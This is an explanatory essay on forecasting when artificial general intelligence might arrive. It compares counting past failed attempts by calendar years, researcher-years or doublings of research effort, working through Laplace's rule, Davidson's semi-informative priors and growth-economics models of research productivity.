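# Calendar years, researcher-years or doublings of effort: how research productivity bears on counting attempts at AGI

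## Three ways to count attempts at AGI, and the model of research behind them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at no greater cost. Researchers usually date the field of artificial intelligence from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College. The workshop's proposal rested on the conjecture that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence, and something like AGI has been among the field's central aims ever since. Research has not yet produced AGI, and forecasters want to know how much that failure should lower their estimate of the chance of success in the coming years.

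One way to forecast AGI is to treat past research as a run of failed attempts. If a thousand attempts have failed, the next few will probably fail too, but a forecaster can learn very little from three failures. The forecast therefore depends heavily on what counts as one attempt. It could be a calendar year in which the field was active. It could be a researcher-year, which is one year of work by one researcher, so a year with ten thousand researchers contains ten thousand attempts. Or it could be a fixed percentage increase in all the research done so far, so going from 1,000 researcher-years to 2,000 counts the same as going from 100,000 to 200,000. AI research has grown enormously since 1956, so most of the calendar years are from early on, when few people worked on the problem, while most of the researcher-years are recent.

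### Laplace's rule of succession

The arithmetic goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, according to someone who knows only that it has risen on each of the last N days. Laplace treated each day as a trial with a constant but unknown chance p of a sunrise. He first gave equal probability to every value of p between 0 and 1, then used Bayes' rule to shift weight towards the values that made the observed record likely. After N sunrises in a row, the expected chance of another is (N + 1)/(N + 2).

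An easier way to remember this is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, then take the fraction of successes. The imaginary trials keep the rule from treating any outcome as certain. Without them, three sunrises would make a fourth certain, and, as Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) points out, any run of years without AGI would put the chance of AGI next year at zero.

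No attempt at AGI has succeeded so far, so after N failed years the rule gives a 1/(N + 2) chance of success in the next year. Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a 2021 report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, works through this calculation to show where the rule goes wrong. Counting from 1956 to the end of 2020 gives 64 failures and a 1/66 chance for the following year, which looks sensible. But the same rule would have given the Dartmouth participants a 50% chance of AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten years. Ambitious research projects hardly ever succeed that fast, and anyone could have known this in 1956.

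A second fault is that dividing the same period into shorter trials raises the estimated chance of AGI, though it should not. Laplace's rule gives the first trial a 50% chance of success however long the trial lasts. The chance of AGI in the first decade is therefore 83% with two-year trials and 99% with one-month trials.

### Davidson's four inputs

Davidson kept the idea of trials with a constant, unknown chance of success and made the rest adjustable. His version has four inputs. The first-trial probability is the chance of success that a forecaster assigns to the first trial, before seeing any failure. The number of virtual successes, Laplace's imaginary successes under another name, sets how stubbornly the forecaster holds to that initial figure. A start date fixes when failures begin to count. Last comes the trial definition: the amount of time, research or some other input that makes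 up one trial. After n failed trials the chance that the next one succeeds is

E(p) = 1 / (γ + n/α)

Here p is the unknown chance that any single trial yields AGI, and E(p) is the forecaster's expected value for p, which is also their probability that the next trial will succeed. The symbol γ is 1 divided by the first-trial probability, so γ = 300 if that probability is 1/300. Finally, α is the number of virtual successes, and n is the number of failures since the start date.

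The formula comes from the same counting method as Laplace's rule. The forecaster starts with α imaginary successes and β imaginary failures, so the probability of success on the first trial is α/(α + β). Each real failure adds one to the failures, so after n of them the fraction of successes is α/(α + β + n). Dividing top and bottom by α gives the expression above, with γ = (α + β)/α. (The forecaster's belief about p is a beta distribution, and it remains a beta distribution after each trial.) Laplace's rule is the special case γ = 2 and α = 1.

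In the denominator, γ reflects how hard AGI seemed before anyone tried, and n/α is the amount added by the failures so far. When trials are calendar years, Davidson favours a first-trial probability between 1/1000 and 1/100, with 1/300 as his central figure. He based that range on how often comparable efforts succeed, such as a serious scientific field's explicit attempts to build a technology. With γ = 300 and α = 1, the 64 failures to the end of 2020 lower the annual chance from 1/300 to 1/364. This drop is less than a fifth because 64 years of failure are not very surprising if AGI was expected to take a long time. Under Laplace's rule, by contrast, the chance falls from 1/2 to 1/66.

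The number of virtual successes matters more when there are many failures relative to γ. In Epoch AI's example, a hundred failures lower an initial chance of 1/100 to 1/200 if α = 1, but only to 1/110 if α = 10. Davidson prefers values of α between 0.5 and 1. He mostly starts counting failures from 1956, but also tries 2000, roughly when researchers could first afford as much computation as he thinks a human brain performs. Starting in 2000 excludes most of the failures.

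Since the first-trial probability is now adjustable, the size of a trial no longer matters. A forecaster who switches from years to months gets twelve times as many trials and makes each about a twelfth as likely to succeed, so the two changes cancel. A note in the edition that Open Philanthropy published calls such a change trivial if it preserves the ratio between the number of trials in one period and the number in another. Switching from years to months preserves this ratio, but switching from years to researcher-years does not, because a year in the 2010s then contains far more trials than a year in the 1960s. The choice between the three counts is therefore a choice about how to spread the trials over history. Whether a percentage trial is a 1% increase or a doubling makes no difference, provided the chance per trial changes with it.

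In the LessWrong discussion of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, one commenter rejects the set-up altogether, objecting that a "first trial" is not clearly defined, that no sensible probability attaches to it, and that it would in any case have no bearing on the success of later trials. To meet this objection, a forecaster can drop the trials, as Davidson suggests, and start from a probability distribution over the total input that AGI will require. The formula then describes one family of such distributions. This removes the odd idea that researchers roll dice once a year, but the forecaster still has to choose the unit for that total, which could be years, researcher-years, or their logarithm.

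A constant chance per trial is also plainly false for the early years, since nobody was going to build AGI in 1957. Davidson therefore ran simulations in which researchers must complete several steps in sequence before AGI arrives, and set the chance of success within a century to match the constant-chance model. The sequential model gave much lower chances at first. After about fifty years, the two models' chances of success in the following year were within a factor of 2 of each other, because by then, for all the forecaster knows, only one step is left.

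The method's main limitation is that it uses only the inputs to research and the fact that AGI has not arrived, leaving out everything anyone has learned about what AI systems can do. Davidson presents the result as a starting point for forecasters to revise, and concedes that some people consider the evidence he excludes the most important.

### A model of how research advances technology

Nothing so far favours one count over another. To connect the counts with evidence one needs some account of how research turns into progress, and economists have a standard one. With A for the level of technology and L for the number of researchers at work, it reads

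Ȧ = δ L^λ A^φ

The dot means a rate of change, so Ȧ is how much technology improves per unit of time. The constant δ only sets the units. The pace of improvement depends on how many people are doing research and on how far the technology has already come. The exponent λ (lambda), the returns to parallel research, sets how strongly it depends on the number of researchers, and φ (phi), the returns to past research, sets how strongly it depends on existing technology.

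If the technology doubles in quality while the number of researchers stays the same, each researcher adds 2^φ times as much as before.

- At φ = 1 that is twice as much. Since the technology is also twice as good, it goes on improving by the same percentage each year.
- At φ = 0.5 each researcher adds about 1.4 times as much. That is more in absolute terms, but percentage growth falls by roughly 30%.
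- At φ = 0 each adds the same amount as before, and percentage growth halves.
- At φ = −1 each adds half as much, and percentage growth falls to a quarter.

*Growth and Ideas*, a survey by the growth economist Jones, describes φ as the net effect of two forces. Earlier discoveries help later researchers, but researchers may also find the obvious ideas first, leaving harder ones for their successors. When φ is between 0 and 1, past work increases the absolute improvement each researcher contributes. Research productivity in the economists' sense, the growth rate of the technology divided by the number of researchers, still falls. Whenever φ is below 1, a field needs more and more researchers to keep up steady percentage growth.

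The other exponent, λ, describes how output changes when more people work at the same time. Doubling the number of researchers multiplies output by 2^λ, which is 2 at λ = 1, about 1.4 at λ = 0.5, and 1 (no increase) at λ = 0. Jones expects λ to be below 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's discoveries.

Influential growth models of the early 1990s set φ at 1, which makes the growth rate of technology depend on the number of researchers. Under these models, a growing research workforce should have brought ever faster growth. Jones (1995) argued in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* that the record of the industrialised economies contradicts this, and proposed a modified model that allows φ to be below 1. Davidson applies that model to AI.

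The model alone does not predict when AGI will arrive, so Davidson also assumes that every 1% improvement in A has the same unknown chance of producing it. He calls this "not a trivial claim" and gives two reasons for it. The assumption suits a forecaster who doesn't know, even to within a factor of ten or a hundred, how much better the technology must become. Successive 1% improvements also seem to him to involve similar amounts of real progress.

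A has no natural unit, which is another reason to assume that every 1% gain in A has the same chance of producing AGI. If one analyst's index of AI technology is the square of another's, a 1% gain on the second index is always a gain of about 2% on the first, so the two analysts will spread trials over history in the same way. They will disagree about the value of φ, but not about whether it is below 1. If they instead assumed that every absolute gain in A has the same chance, they would spread trials differently, because equal steps on one index are unequal steps on the other.

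### Which values give which count

Dividing both sides of the model by A gives the growth rate of the technology:

Ȧ/A = δ L^λ A^(φ − 1)

Davidson assumes that trials accumulate in proportion to this growth rate. We need to evaluate the right-hand side for different values of the exponents.

If φ = 1, the last factor equals 1 and the growth rate no longer depends on the level of technology. If λ = 1 as well, the growth rate is δL. Each researcher then contributes the same percentage improvement in every period, so each researcher-year is a trial of the same size. The count by raw effort is the sum of these researcher-years. If λ = 0 instead, the growth rate is just δ. Technology then improves by a fixed percentage a year however many researchers work on it, so the trial is a calendar year.

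If φ is below 1 and λ = 1, the level of technology stays in the equation and progress gets harder as it proceeds. Moving the A terms to one side and adding up over time, from a starting level close to zero, gives

A^(1 − φ) / (1 − φ) = δR, and so A = k R^(1/(1 − φ))

where R is the total of researcher-years to date and k is a constant. Technology is a power of cumulative research. Doubling R therefore multiplies A by the same factor, 2^(1/(1 − φ)), whether the field is going from ten researcher-years to twenty or from a million to two million. At φ = 0.5 the factor is 4, and at φ = 0 it is 2. Equal percentage increases in R bring equal percentage improvements in A, and hence equal numbers of trials. This is the count by log effort. The exact value of φ drops out of it, because a forecaster can absorb the size of the factor into the first-trial probability.

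The abrupt jump from raw effort at φ = 1 to log effort just below it comes from letting A start near zero. If technology starts at a positive level, that level represents an inherited stock of research, R₀, and the number of trials grows with the logarithm of 1 + R/R₀, where R is now the research done since the start. While new research is small compared with the inherited stock, this logarithm is nearly linear, so each researcher-year counts about the same. The closer φ is to 1, the larger R₀ becomes and the longer the nearly linear stretch lasts. A φ of 0.99 would behave like raw effort for a very long time. The inherited stock also makes the first researcher-year a finite percentage increase, rather than an infinite increase on nothing.

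A second set of assumptions also leads to counting attempts by calendar year. Jones shows that if φ is below 1, λ is above 0, and the number of researchers grows at a steady exponential rate g, technology settles into steady growth at rate λg/(1 − φ), or g/(1 − φ) in the simple case of λ = 1. Each calendar year then brings the same percentage improvement and the same number of trials. Headcount matters a great deal here, but its growth exactly offsets the growing difficulty of the work.

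| Returns to past research (φ) | Returns to parallel research (λ) | Path of the research effort | What counts as one trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | any | a researcher-year (raw effort) |
| below 1 | 1 | any | a fixed percentage increase in cumulative researcher-years (log effort) |
| 1 | 0 | any | a calendar year |
| below 1 | above 0 | steady exponential growth | a calendar year, and equally a fixed percentage increase in cumulative researcher-years |

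The third and fourth rows both end in calendar years, but they rest on very different assumptions. In the third, extra researchers are useless, so a field could lose nine-tenths of its staff without slowing down. In the fourth, extra researchers help, and counting calendar years works only because the number of researchers has followed a smooth curve. If the number leaves that curve, calendar years give the wrong count of trials, while log effort (at λ = 1) still gives the right one. Even on the curve, the number of trials per year depends on the growth rate, so a year in a fast-growing field contains more trials than a year in a slow-growing one. Davidson takes AI research to be growing at 11% a year, against 4.3% for American research as a whole, which is why his central probability of AGI by 2036 roughly doubles when he moves from calendar years to log effort.

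The table leaves out some combinations of φ and λ. With φ below 1 and λ = 0, progress gets harder and adding researchers doesn't help, so each doubling of the time elapsed counts as the same number of trials. The second decade then counts as much as the next two decades together. With φ = 1 and λ between 0 and 1, the count falls between one based on calendar time and one based on raw effort. Davidson also notes that counting raw effort would fit the model if equal absolute gains in A, rather than equal percentage gains, had the same chance of producing AGI. This works exactly when φ = 0, so that every researcher-year adds the same absolute amount to A. He also tried making the number of trials in a year depend only on the logarithm of that year's headcount. This produced plausible-looking curves, but he found no simple way to derive it from the model.

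### Sixty years of steady doubling

Suppose the number of researchers in a field doubles every five years, or grows about 15% a year, for sixty years. Suppose the cumulative total of researcher-years also doubles every five years, which requires the field to start with earlier research worth about seven years of work at the initial pace. How much of the field's history falls in the last ten years?

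The last decade accounts for 10 of the 60 calendar years, or about 17%. It also accounts for about 17% of log effort, or two of the twelve doublings, because the two shares are equal under steady growth. But cumulative research effort quadruples in the last decade, so that decade holds 75% of all the research ever done. The first thirty years together hold less than 2%.

The difference between the counts grows when one looks ahead. If effort keeps doubling at the same rate, the next decade will contain a sixth as many trials as the first sixty years when counted by calendar years or doublings of effort, but three times as many when counted by researcher-years. Someone who counts researcher-years can therefore regard the sixty years of failure as a small number of trials compared with those to come. Whether that makes the forecast more optimistic also depends on the first-trial probability,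 since a forecaster who expects so many trials may well give each a smaller chance of success.

Counting by the calendar and counting by log effort give equivalent results under steady growth, but they differ when growth is disturbed. If the field has ten times its normal number of researchers for one year, no matter which, that year counts as one by the calendar and ten by raw effort. A normal year raises the cumulative total of research by 14.9%, or a fifth of a doubling. The crowded year adds ten times as much research and raises the total by 149%, or 1.31 doublings. By log effort, it therefore counts as 1.31 divided by 0.2, or 6.6 normal years.

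| Count | Share of trials in the last decade | One year at ten times the normal headcount |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 17% | 1 normal year |
| Log effort | 17% | 6.6 normal years |
| Raw effort | 75% | 10 normal years |

By raw effort, the nine extra years' worth of research still count in full after the surge ends. By log effort, the surge mostly brings forward gains that the field would have made later. If headcount drops back to its old path, the following year counts for only about half a normal year, because the same amount of research is now a smaller percentage of a larger total. The field is 5.6 normal years ahead of schedule when the surge ends and 1.8 years ahead ten years later.

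These figures for log effort use λ = 1, which means that ten times as many people do ten times as much research. Davidson makes the same simplification and says that a lower value would not change his results. He is right for a field on a steady growth path, because a lower λ slows progress by the same proportion every year and a change in the first-trial probability offsets this. In a surge, however, the value of λ does matter. At λ = 0.5, a tenfold workforce produces only about 3.2 times as much research in the year, and that year counts as about 3 normal years instead of 6.6.

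## The case for counting calendar years

In many fields, the number of researchers has grown exponentially over the decades, yet progress has continued at about the same pace each year. If AI is one of these fields, a forecaster can ignore the size of the workforce and count calendar years.

In Cotton-Barratt's summary, the philosopher Nicholas Rescher observed in *Scientific Progress* (1978) that the number of first-rate discoveries in natural science rises linearly with time while the resources going into science rise exponentially. Each decade uses far more resources than the one before and yields about as many major discoveries. Cotton-Barratt, who wrote about research priorities for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, sees the same pattern in American drug approvals, which have come at a roughly constant rate although the resources behind them have grown exponentially. The Slate Star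 Codex blog post *Is Science Slowing Down?* (2018) relays similar data on crops. Soybean yields kept growing by about 1% a year while research on crops grew somewhere between 6-fold and 24-fold, depending on the measure. Corn fits the pattern less well, since its yield growth of about 3% a year seems to have slowed.

If equal numbers of major discoveries bring equal chances of AGI, and the field makes major discoveries at a constant rate, then each calendar year counts as one trial.

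Serial constraints would be a stronger reason to count calendar years. These are steps that must wait for an earlier step, or that take a fixed time however many people work on them. A study that follows patients for ten years takes ten years with any number of doctors. If steps like this set the pace of AI research, the field's recent growth is no reason to expect more progress in the next decade than in the last.

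Years are also easy to count, whereas estimates of the AI workforce differ widely. Davidson found sources implying that AI research grows by 3% to 21% a year. With his central first-trial probability, the chance of AGI by 2036, seen from the end of 2020, is 3.2% if growth is 3% and 11% if it is 21%. He also has to choose a normal growth rate for a research field to convert a chance per year into a chance per percentage increase in effort. Raising that rate from 4.3% to 8.6% lowers his central figure for log effort from about 8% to 5.1%. Counting calendar years requires neither growth rate and gives a 4.2% chance.

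A forecaster who counts years still has to choose a starting year. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, starting in 1956 gives an 8.9% chance of AGI by 2036. Starting in 1650, roughly when philosophers began trying to represent rational thought as a system of symbols, gives 3.3%.

### Past inventions as a guide to the annual chance

We can usually find out when people began working on an invention and when they succeeded, but it is much harder to find out how many people worked on it in between. This is a practical reason to count years when learning from past inventions. Davidson's range of 1/1000 to 1/100 a year rests on records of such dates and some looser comparisons. He used four reference classes, which are groups of cases similar enough to AGI to suggest how long it might take.

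| Reference class | Evidence | Suggested first-trial probability per year | Davidson's view of its value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | 11 past achievements, with a median time of 75 years | at least 1/3000; 1/300 on a conservative estimate and 1/50 on an optimistic one | most informative |
| Developments that transformed work and society | two in history, by assumption | below 1/130 | somewhat informative |
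| Transformative technologies that scientific fields were pursuing in 2020 | ten under way, with fewer than 0.5 expected to arrive within a decade | below 1/100 | weakly informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | an open conjecture has about a 1/170 chance of a solution each year | about 1/170 | least informative |

Davidson's central figure of 1/300 implies a 25% chance of AGI within the first hundred years of effort and a median wait of 299 years. That is about four times the median for the 11 achievements. The list contains only successes, so he lowered the conservative estimate to allow for projects that failed or are still unfinished. His best data are on mathematical conjectures, but he doubts that proving a theorem is much like building AGI. He calls all four arguments fairly weak and thinks reasonable estimates could differ from his by a factor of three or more. Across his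 preferred range, the calendar count gives a 1.5% to 8.9% chance of AGI by 2036.

These classes support counting calendar years less than they seem to. A record of 75 years leaves out how fast the field was growing. Applying it directly to AI assumes either that growth makes no difference or that AI has grown at about the same rate as those fields. The four classes also do not all count years equally. Davidson assumed that the chance of a transformative development in a given year is proportional to that year's technological progress.

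### Fallenstein and Mennen's "time to taxi"

Forecasters can also use elapsed time without any reference class, as Benja Fallenstein and Alex Mennen do in the model they propose in *Predicting AGI* (2013). Fallenstein was a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, and Mennen was a student at Berkeley.

The paper announced in MIRI's post *New Paper* aims to predict when researchers will have a clear idea of how much progress remains before AGI, rather than when AGI itself will arrive. In a metaphor quoted in the post, it compares reaching that stage to an aircraft starting to taxi to the runway before it takes off. "Time to taxi" is the wait until that stage begins.

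The choice makes sense for a method that uses only elapsed time. Once people can see how much work is left, they have much better evidence than the number of years that have passed. Davidson makes the same point about colonising Mars. We can rule out a colony in the near future without counting failed years, because the preparations would be visible, but the count might help predict when the preparations will start.

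Fallenstein and Mennen gave the time to taxi a Pareto distribution. If t₀ years have already passed without the event, the chance that it still has not happened after t years in total is

(t₀/t)^α

The exponent α corresponds to the number of virtual successes in Davidson's formula. A larger α makes a long further wait less likely. They justified this distribution in three ways:

- Dimensional analysis. The forecaster has only one quantity measured in years, the time elapsed so far. With no other timescale to compare it to, the chance that the total wait will double has to be the same after 10 years as after 100, and only a Pareto distribution has this property.
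- Stable distributions. These are the shapes that sums of many independent random quantities tend towards. All of them except the bell curve have a long tail that falls off like a Pareto distribution.
- Laplace's rule. Applying it to shorter and shorter trials leads to a Pareto distribution with α = 1.

With α = 1, the chance that the total wait will at least double is 50%. Counting from 1956, 57 years had passed by 2013, so the model put the median start of taxiing 57 years later, in 2070. It gave a 34% chance of taxiing within 30 years and a 20% chance of its starting between 40 and 90 years out. (A machine-generated abstract of the paper gives the same 20% but puts the chance within 30 years at 13%. No single Pareto distribution produces both of those figures.)

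The model puts a lot of probability on the near future even though its median is far off. A bell curve with the same median and a standard deviation of 20 years would put only 9% on the first 30 years. Fallenstein and Mennen concluded that people preparing for AGI should give more weight to short-term strategies than they would under a less skewed distribution with the same median.

Davidson objects that the doubling property is absurd near the start of a project. It would make success in the second year, after one failed year, as likely as success in the next thirty after thirty failed years. Like Laplace's rule, the Pareto distribution leaves out how hard AGI seemed at the start. His own distributions take on the Pareto shape only after far more failures than the first-trial probability would lead one to expect. With a first-trial probability of 1/300 a year, 57 failures are far too few.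 His central inputs give about an 8% chance of AGI in the 30 years after 2013. This is not directly comparable with the 34%, because taxiing should come earlier than AGI, but both forecasters count the same 57 years, and most of the gap comes from what each believed before counting any failures.

### When growth speeds up or stalls

Rescher's observation fits log effort as well as it fits calendar time, because the two counts agree as long as effort grows steadily.

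Cotton-Barratt gives an example from medicine. Suppose resources for medical research grow by 3% a year, and healthy life expectancy rises by six months a decade. That is 0.6 months of progress per year, or 0.6 months per 3% increase in resources. The two descriptions are equally accurate while resource growth stays at 3% a year. If it then rises to 6%, the first description still implies six months of progress per decade, but the second implies nearly twelve.

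Rescher took his observation to mean that returns to resources are logarithmic. He expected science to advance more and more slowly in a world whose economy had stopped growing. But counting calendar years implies that such a world would keep accumulating trials at the same rate as before.

In the earlier example, a field's headcount and cumulative research doubled every five years for sixty years. A lasting change in that field's growth rate makes the counts differ much more than a single crowded year does. The table gives log effort in "normal years", each a fifth of a doubling, on the assumption that twice as many people do twice as much research.

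| Headcount from year 60 onwards | Next decade, by calendar | Next decade, by log effort | Decade after that, by log effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| stays at its current level | 10 | 6.3 | 3.3 |
| keeps doubling every five years | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| doubles every two and a half years | 10 | 15.4 | 19.6 |

In the first row, the field loses no researchers, but its second decade without growth counts as only a third of a normal decade when measured by log effort. Cotton-Barratt points out that a field's share of the economy can rise exponentially for some decades but not indefinitely, so every field that grows faster than the economy must eventually slow down. Counting calendar years after the slowdown will give too many trials, unless the extra researchers were contributing nothing.

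Independent support for counting calendar years has to come from that exception. If serial steps set the pace, the number of researchers makes no difference in any row of the table.

Progress may not even be steady in a young field. Cotton-Barratt cites Roland Wagner-Döbler's comparison of the number of first-rate contributors in a field with its total number of contributors. The relationship was logarithmic in mature fields, but in young ones the number of first-rate contributors rose with the square root of the total. If the total doubles every five years, its square root doubles every ten, so the latest decade would contain half of all the first-rate contributors so far. Counting calendar years gives that decade 17% of the trials in the sixty-year field. This is weak evidence against counting calendar years, because Cotton-Barratt doubts that the number of first-rate contributors is a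 good measure of progress, and it applies only as long as AI research behaves like a young field.

### Years before 1956

Counting every year equally leads to strange results if the start date is early enough. One could argue that people have been trying to automate their work since the first societies, so the count should begin in 5000 BC. That would add almost 7,000 failed years before the Dartmouth workshop. The chance of AGI by 2036 would then be about 0.2%, whether the first-trial probability was 1/50 or 1/1000.

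Davidson rejects this because technology now advances much faster than it did in ancient times, so an ancient year had a much smaller chance of producing AGI. He therefore gives earlier years less weight, setting the average year between 1956 and 2020 at one trial. He tried three ways of doing so:

- Weighting each year by world population, on the idea that twice as many people make twice as much progress, gives 168 trials between 5000 BC and 1956.
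- Weighting by the percentage growth of the world economy gives 220.
- Weighting by technological progress, measured as the percentage growth of French GDP per person, gives 139. He chose France because it has usable data and was close to the technological frontier in both Roman and modern times.

Davidson considers the later measures on this list more relevant but harder to estimate. The third probably undercounts ancient progress, because a better plough often increased the population rather than incomes. By any of the three measures, an average year before 1956 counts for between a fiftieth and a thirtieth of a modern year.

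Counting the earlier years lowers the forecast modestly. With one virtual success, each earlier failure adds one to the denominator of Davidson's formula, so the 139 trials lower a first-trial probability of 1/300 in 5000 BC to 1/439 in 1956. The chance of AGI by 2036 falls from 4.2% to 3.1%, and the other two weightings give 2.9% and 2.7%. The drop is larger for someone who starts out very optimistic. A first-trial probability of 1/2 gives a 20% chance if the count begins in 1956, but only 5% to 7% if it includes the earlier years.

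These weights keep the long history from swamping the forecast by abandoning the principle that every year counts the same. Weighting by population counts effort, treating everyone alive as a contributor. The other two weightings count percentage improvements, which is also how Davidson justifies log effort. Even his calendar count for AI excludes years without research, since he defines a trial as a year of sustained AI research. A forecaster who discounts the Bronze Age because few people were alive and technology barely improved needs a separate reason to count 1960 and 2020 equally. Serial constraints would be one such reason. Another would be evidence that AI has improved by about the same percentage every year since 1956, though this would justify counting calendar years only for as long as that pace held.

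## The case for counting every researcher-year equally

If researchers make separate attempts at AGI, each with the same chance of success, twice as many researchers make twice as many attempts. A researcher-year should then count the same whenever it takes place, and 1960 should count for much less than 2020 because far fewer people were working on AI.

Suppose there are 10,000 approaches that might lead to AGI, exactly one of them works, and a researcher can test one a year. The first test has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. After 1,000 failures, the chance for the next test is only slightly higher, at 1 in 9,000. That chance is the same whether ten people spent a century on the 1,000 tests or a thousand people spent a year, provided that nobody repeated a test and no test had to wait for the result of another.

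### More people, more ideas

Growth economists have built models on similar reasoning, though they were writing about population and the whole economy, not about AGI. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, assumes that each person's chance of inventing something does not depend on how many other people there are. He takes from the economists Simon Kuznets and Julian Simon the view that a larger population speeds up technological change because it contains more potential inventors. The same idea underlies Simon's belief that living conditions will go on improving, according to Collins, in *More people, more ideas*. With p for population and g for each person's research productivity, Kremer's simplest model reads

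Ȧ/A = gp

This is the research model with φ = 1, λ = 1 and everyone alive counted as a researcher, so each person-year improves technology by the same percentage.

Kremer also assumes that for most of history better technology soon led to a larger population rather than higher incomes. The population growth rate then reflects how fast technology was improving, and it should rise in proportion to population. His data from one million BC to 1990 fit this well. World population grew by about 0.0003% a year at the start and 2% a year in the 1960s, with annual growth about half a percentage point higher for each extra billion people. Growth has slowed since, which Kremer explains by falling fertility at high incomes. He also found that among societies with no technological contact, those with larger initial populations had faster technological change. That is hard to reconcile with λ = 0, where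 extra people make no difference.

Counting raw effort requires φ = 1 as well as λ = 1, and Kremer's evidence for φ = 1 is much weaker. If each invention added a fixed absolute amount to technology (φ = 0), population growth would rise with roughly the two-thirds power of population, or the 0.9 power in a version with capital. Kremer considers the historical data compatible with those exponents too. When he combined the population record with modern growth rates, he got φ = 0.4 and an exponent of 1.2 on population. With those values, doubling the number of people more than doubles the output of ideas, but each person's percentage contribution shrinks as technology advances.

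*Endogenous Technological Change* (Romer, 1990) also uses a model with φ = 1. Its central idea is that designs are nonrival, meaning that any number of people can use the same design at once. Every researcher can therefore draw on everything discovered so far, and in the model, doubling the existing technology doubles what each researcher adds to it. But nonrivalry explains only why earlier discoveries help later researchers, not how much, so it is just as compatible with φ = 0.4. Romer also measures research effort by human capital, meaning education and training, so a large population is not enough for growth. By that measure, two researcher-years count equally only if the researchers are equally skilled.

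### Young fields

The list of 10,000 approaches is most realistic early in a field's life, when researchers can spread out without repeating one another and easy ideas remain. Cotton-Barratt argues that research fields generally get about the same return from each doubling of resources, but he expects this rule to fail at the very start, when returns may be higher.

His evidence is that returns follow a square-root law in young fields and a logarithmic one in mature fields. It comes from Wagner-Döbler's *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research* (2001), which uses publication data on 19th-century mathematics and physics. Young fields therefore come closer than mature ones to returns proportional to effort, but still fall well short. Under a square-root law, four times as many contributors include only twice as many first-rate ones, and the last decade of the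 sixty-year field holds half of the trials, compared with 75% when counting by raw effort.

The result also depends on what counts as output. Wagner-Döbler found that the higher the quality of the work, the more slowly it grew, but that new formulas, theorems and axioms showed constant or increasing returns, which he calls scientific "mass production". This gives some support to counting raw effort if AGI needs a great many ordinary results, but not if it needs a few exceptional ones. The ratio between manpower and first-rate contributors also fluctuated strongly, so neither law would be much use for predicting a particular decade.

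### Whether φ must equal exactly 1

Davidson considers it unreasonable to count every researcher-year equally. Doing so follows from his research model only if φ is exactly 1, and he sees no empirical support for that value. Kremer thinks φ = 1 is possible, because economic growth rates have risen over the long run and the steadiness of productivity growth after the Second World War may have had temporary causes. He rules out values above 1, because they would have made growth accelerate far more during the 20th century than it did. The evidence that Jones and later economists have gathered favours values below 1.

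Even so, requiring φ to be exactly 1 is too strict. If a field starts with an inherited stock of research, researcher-years count almost equally at first even when φ is below 1, and they do so for longer the closer φ is to 1. The table shows how gradually the measure changes from researcher-years to log effort for a field that did three-quarters of its research in the last of its six decades.

| Research done in sixty years, as a multiple of the inherited stock | Share of trials in the last decade |
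|---|---|
| 0.1 | 74% |
| 1 | 68% |
| 10 | 48% |
| 100 | 29% |
| 4,095 | 17% |

The bottom row is the original sixty-year example. Counting researcher-years equally works well while a field has done less research than it inherited, but badly once it has done a hundred times what it inherited. AI began with a good deal of mathematics and electronics to build on, but it is hard to say how many researcher-years of AI work this inheritance was worth.

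### Equal absolute gains in technology

The alternative that Davidson mentions and rejects, an equal chance of AGI for every absolute gain in technology, leads to raw effort only if φ = 0. With λ = 1, dividing the research equation by the number of researchers gives the amount that one researcher-year adds:

Ȧ/L = δA^φ

δA^φ = δ at every level of A only if φ = 0

For any φ above 0, later researcher-years add more technology than earlier ones and so contain more trials. At φ = 0.5, technology grows with the square of cumulative research, so the 100,000th researcher-year would count ten times as much as the 10,000th.

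The list of 10,000 approaches fits this version better than it fits φ = 1. If A is the number of approaches that researchers have tested, each researcher-year adds one to it, however many came before, and each approach is equally likely to be the right one. So someone can believe in independent attempts without accepting φ = 1, but they do have to accept φ = 0, which Kremer treats as an extreme example.

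Davidson has two reasons for treating equal percentage gains, rather than equal absolute gains, as equal numbers of trials. The first is that if an improvement from 100 units of technology to 101 is one trial, an improvement from 10,000 to 10,100 is a hundred trials, yet he doubts that the second brings more real progress. He acknowledges that this is only an impression. His second reason, deep uncertainty about how much technology must improve, is stronger, because a forecaster who could list the possible approaches would know far more about the difficulty of AGI than anyone does.

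### A narrow span of years

When research grows exponentially, counting raw effort concentrates the probability of AGI in a short period. Davidson sees no reason why someone deeply uncertain about AGI should strongly favour its arrival after 50 years of research over 30 or 70.

His own formula shows how narrow the spike is. With one virtual success and a small chance per researcher-year, the probability that AGI has still not arrived after R researcher-years is

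1 / (1 + R/M)

where M is the median number of researcher-years required. This equals 75% at a third of M and 25% at three times M, so half of the probability lies between those points. That is a ninefold range of effort, but a field whose cumulative research doubles every five years crosses it in 16 years. If trials are calendar years and the median is 299 of them, the corresponding range runs from about 100 years to about 900.

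The spike therefore reflects a belief that AGI's difficulty has an even chance of falling within a particular ninefold range. Anyone with good grounds for this belief should accept a narrow span of years, because so much of the research happens in so little time. A forecaster who lacks such grounds can spread the probability out by using fewer virtual successes. With 0.1 instead of 1, half of the probability covers about 80 years, though 0.1 is well below the range of 0.5 to 1 that Davidson prefers. Using fewer virtual successes also removes much of the difference between the counts, because a wider spread comes closer to giving every doubling of effort the same chance.

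### A thousand years of failure

Counting raw effort also keeps the chance of success in the coming year from falling as long as research grows exponentially. Each failed researcher-year lowers the chance that the next will succeed, but the growing number of researchers makes up for it. If cumulative research doubles every five years, the annual chance rises towards 13% and levels off. Davidson finds it unreasonable for a forecaster to stay as hopeful after a thousand, or even a million, years of growing but failed effort.

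But such growth could not last a thousand years, since the workforce would have to double 200 times. Davidson expects the number of AI researchers to level off by 2100. Once it does, each year adds the same number of trials to a growing total of failures, so the annual chance of AGI falls under raw effort too. A field that kept doubling its staff for a century would also probably have made progress that attracted people to it. Davidson concedes that he does not treat growth in the workforce as evidence of progress in any of his counts.

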